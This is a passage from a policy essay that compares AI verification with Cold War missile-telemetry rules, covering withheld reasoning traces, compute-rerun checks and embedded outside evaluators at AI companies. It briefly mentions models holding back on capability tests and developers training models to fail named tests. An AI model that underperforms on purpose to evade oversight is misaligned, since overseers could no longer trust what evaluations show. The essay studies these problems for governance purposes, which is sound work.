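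Measurements of AI capability are imprecise. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too low. The 95 per cent interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

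Benchmark scores can differ even more from performance in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the difference is probably because benchmark problems are tidier than the jobs people give a model at work. An outsider with only the benchmark would not know which figure to use.

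AI analysts can collect test data much faster than missile analysts could. Brown's missile analysts expected about 20 test flights spread over several years, while anyone can put thousands of questions to a public model on the day it appears. But if a rival holds back a finished model for six months before releasing it, then on METR's trend the model's time horizon will be about a third of what the rival has reached by the time outsiders can test it.

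## Whether a telemetry rule could work for AI agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face the question Vance and Gromyko faced in 1978 of how much a tester may keep secret when the limits can be checked only with the tester's own data. SALT II let each side encrypt telemetry unless that impeded verification, while START made each side hand over its tapes. AI companies have begun something closer to the START approach by admitting outside assessors, though the companies largely control the terms.

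### What AI developers keep back

Soviet engineers encrypted a signal that American antennas still received. AI developers mostly send no signal, so their secrecy is more like the "tape bucket", a capsule that would have stored a missile's readings instead of broadcasting them. The closest match to encrypted telemetry is the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Companies usually show users a summary of it or nothing.

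The table lists information that developers withhold and the rules it could help to check. The rules on hacking skill and safety training come from Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, discussed below.

| Withheld | Rule it could help to check | Ordinary reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning traces | Stop training if a model reaches a set level of hacking skill (traces may show that it held back on the test) | Rivals could train their own models on them |
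| Training records | A limit on computing, or a requirement for certain safety training | They reveal data and methods |
| Results on unreleased models | The hacking rule, before the model is on sale | They reveal plans to competitors |

Disclosure about training data is especially limited. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI companies disclose, gave OpenAI a zero for disclosing how it acquired the training data for two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public information and material from partners.

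Companies also have a strong reason to hide the traces, because a competitor's model trained on full traces can learn the steps as well as the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). American analysts could learn about the SS-18 from an intercepted tape of its flight, but the tape did not help them much to build one, whereas a competitor can use a large collection of reasoning traces to develop a rival product.

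If an AI treaty adopted the SALT II clause, an American company could withhold its traces and say it was guarding against copying. Chinese officials would then have to show that they could not check a limit without the traces, just as American officials had to show that a coded channel impeded verification.

### Proposals that draw on arms control

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspections to judge how hard it would be to check rules on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. It found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of treaty. This is limited evidence that the systems work, because few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, and nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed.

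Earlier verification systems have failed. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the rules.

Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI would be no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons. Researchers would need methods for inspecting chips without exposing users' data, and governments would need to set up an early, incomplete system that they could strengthen later. Baker noted that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

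The history of telemetry supports this only in part, because a strong rule can also give way to a weak one. START replaced the telemetry clause in SALT II, a treaty missing from Baker's list, with a far stronger rule. But New START then capped the exchange at five launches a year for each side, and in practice the two governments agreed to share only one each.

Baker later worked on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which proposes six layers of checks. Some would run on the chips, some on separate devices, and some would depend on people, including whistleblowers. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make commitments credible without forcing governments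 or companies to expose their secrets.

One of the methods in Baker's later paper is to repeat part of a computation. Roughly, a developer records the state of a training run at regular intervals, and an inspector reruns a few stretches to see whether they lead from one recorded state to the next. If the developer has falsified a share $f$ of the stretches and the inspector reruns $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

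$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one stretch in 20 is falsified, rerunning 45 stretches gives a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one falsified stretch. In a run of 10,000 stretches, those reruns would take less than half a per cent of the original computing. The inspector could do them on the developer's premises and take nothing away. But repeated calculations on AI chips do not always match exactly, so the inspector would have to allow a margin, and a cheating developer could hide small changes within it.

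This check resembles comparing a START telemetry tape with one's own interceptions. It can show that the record of a declared run is false, but it cannot detect a run the developer never declared, just as nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared work. To find undeclared runs, governments would need the satellite photographs and chip counts that outsiders already use to estimate a rival's computing capacity.

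### Deciding what to ask for

The SALT II clause failed in the Standing Consultative Commission when Soviet officials asked which telemetry channels the Americans needed and the Americans would not say. A duty not to impede verification has little effect unless the parties state what verification requires. START's negotiators could list the readings they needed because the treaty limited throw-weight and warheads, and physics determines which readings bear on those limits.

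A treaty that limited the computing used in a training run could also list the evidence needed to check compliance: the number and type of chips, how long they ran, and how much power they drew. A treaty that required models to be safe could not yet include such a list, because no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

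Asking for specific evidence can also show the other side what to hide. If a government names the exact hacking tasks it will use, a developer can train a model to fail them. The government can avoid this by agreeing on the type of test and keeping the questions secret until the day of the test. Random reruns offer the same protection, because the developer can know the whole procedure without knowing which parts the inspector will choose. American analysts in the 1980s could not protect their methods this way, since naming a telemetry channel told Soviet engineers what to hide on the next flight.

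The worry about revealing methods is also smaller when the request doesn't come from a foreign intelligence service. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. These competitors showed the same outside group material that they hide from customers and from each other. An American company might still refuse to show it to an inspector who answers to Beijing.

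### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He called this the key to verifying any promise to slow development. The arrangements that followed give some evidence of how disclosure works when someone can check it.

Even before that, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's tests served the same purpose as interceptors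 under START.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's later claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone who read only the public report would have had no way of knowing.

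Anthropic could have vetoed that review but did not redact any of it. Under newer terms announced on 15 October, it has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. OpenAI named four assessors a month later. The table compares three of these arrangements with START.

| | What the checker gets | What the public learns | If evidence is withheld |
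|---|---|---|---|
| START | Tapes of every missile test, with a partial key | Nothing from the tapes | The other government can complain to a joint commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk staff, for six people | Findings, minus what Anthropic redacts | METR can disclose whether its findings depend on redacted material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Findings, minus what OpenAI redacts | Apollo can explain how this limits its conclusions |
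| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw traces, for six weeks | Findings on released models only | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will publish its requests and the replies, so outsiders will at least see which requests OpenAI refused.

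Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its own promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

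Even long access can leave an assessor with a wide range of estimates. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The company was also unsure of the figure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared its public statement that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Access corrected the misleading impression left by the public statement, but could not produce a precise number.

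*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's access and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The November findings count against the strongest form of that view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The objection about revocable access still holds. A government could also stop sending START tapes, but the other government could then stop sending its own or leave the treaty, while METR has nothing comparable to withhold from Anthropic.

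### Where the comparison breaks down

Some researchers find START a useful model, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as perhaps the closest existing agreement to a limit on advanced AI. Others think arms control is a poor guide. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), treaty monitoring relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and AI has nothing similar for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. Attempts to explain a model by examining its internal workings have not produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

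This is right about harmful behaviour, but it overstates how well missile monitoring worked. American experts disagreed by a factor of two about Soviet accuracy. SALT II and START worked around the problem by limiting things that each side could count or weigh, and did not limit accuracy. An AI agreement could similarly limit chips and computing and leave safety to other arrangements. Such a treaty would be easier to check, but it would not cover much of what people fear about AI.

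A long-range missile has to fly through the open sky, where the other side can track it, but a developer can train and test an AI model indoors. A foreign government would therefore usually have no recording of its own to compare with the records it received.

The AI system a developer tests may also differ from the one it later uses. Engineers could not quickly turn a deployed SS-19 into a heavier missile, but an AI company can retrain a model after an inspection, connect it to new tools, or copy it to any data centre with enough chips. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version could not have caught recent incidents that arose earlier in development. An AI agreement would therefore need something closer to continuous access than START's rule of one tape per flight.

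START's deadlines would also be too slow. A tester had 65 days to hand over its tapes. In November, METR found that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. If that continues, it would grow by about half in 65 days, and about 26-fold over the 17 months that New START allowed in the slowest case.

An AI agreement would also involve different parties. The Soviet government owned its missiles and the factories that made them, but private companies hold most of the records an AI treaty would need. The US government could not promise China the training logs of OpenAI or Anthropic without a law requiring the companies to supply them. Nuclear and chemical treaties offer some precedent because they already cover private industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips with the precursor chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls,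 but warns that every such analogy has significant limits. Bargaining would be harder with more countries and companies than it was between two superpowers, because each would have to trust the checks on all the others.

Baker noted that even a well-designed limit on computing would need updating as developers learned to get more from each operation. Suppose that training efficiency triples every year. After two years, a run at the legal limit would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computing, and governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to hold capability steady. START's negotiators could set a fixed ceiling of 3,600 tonnes on throw-weight because the amount a missile could lift per tonne of throw-weight did not change between 1991 and 2009.
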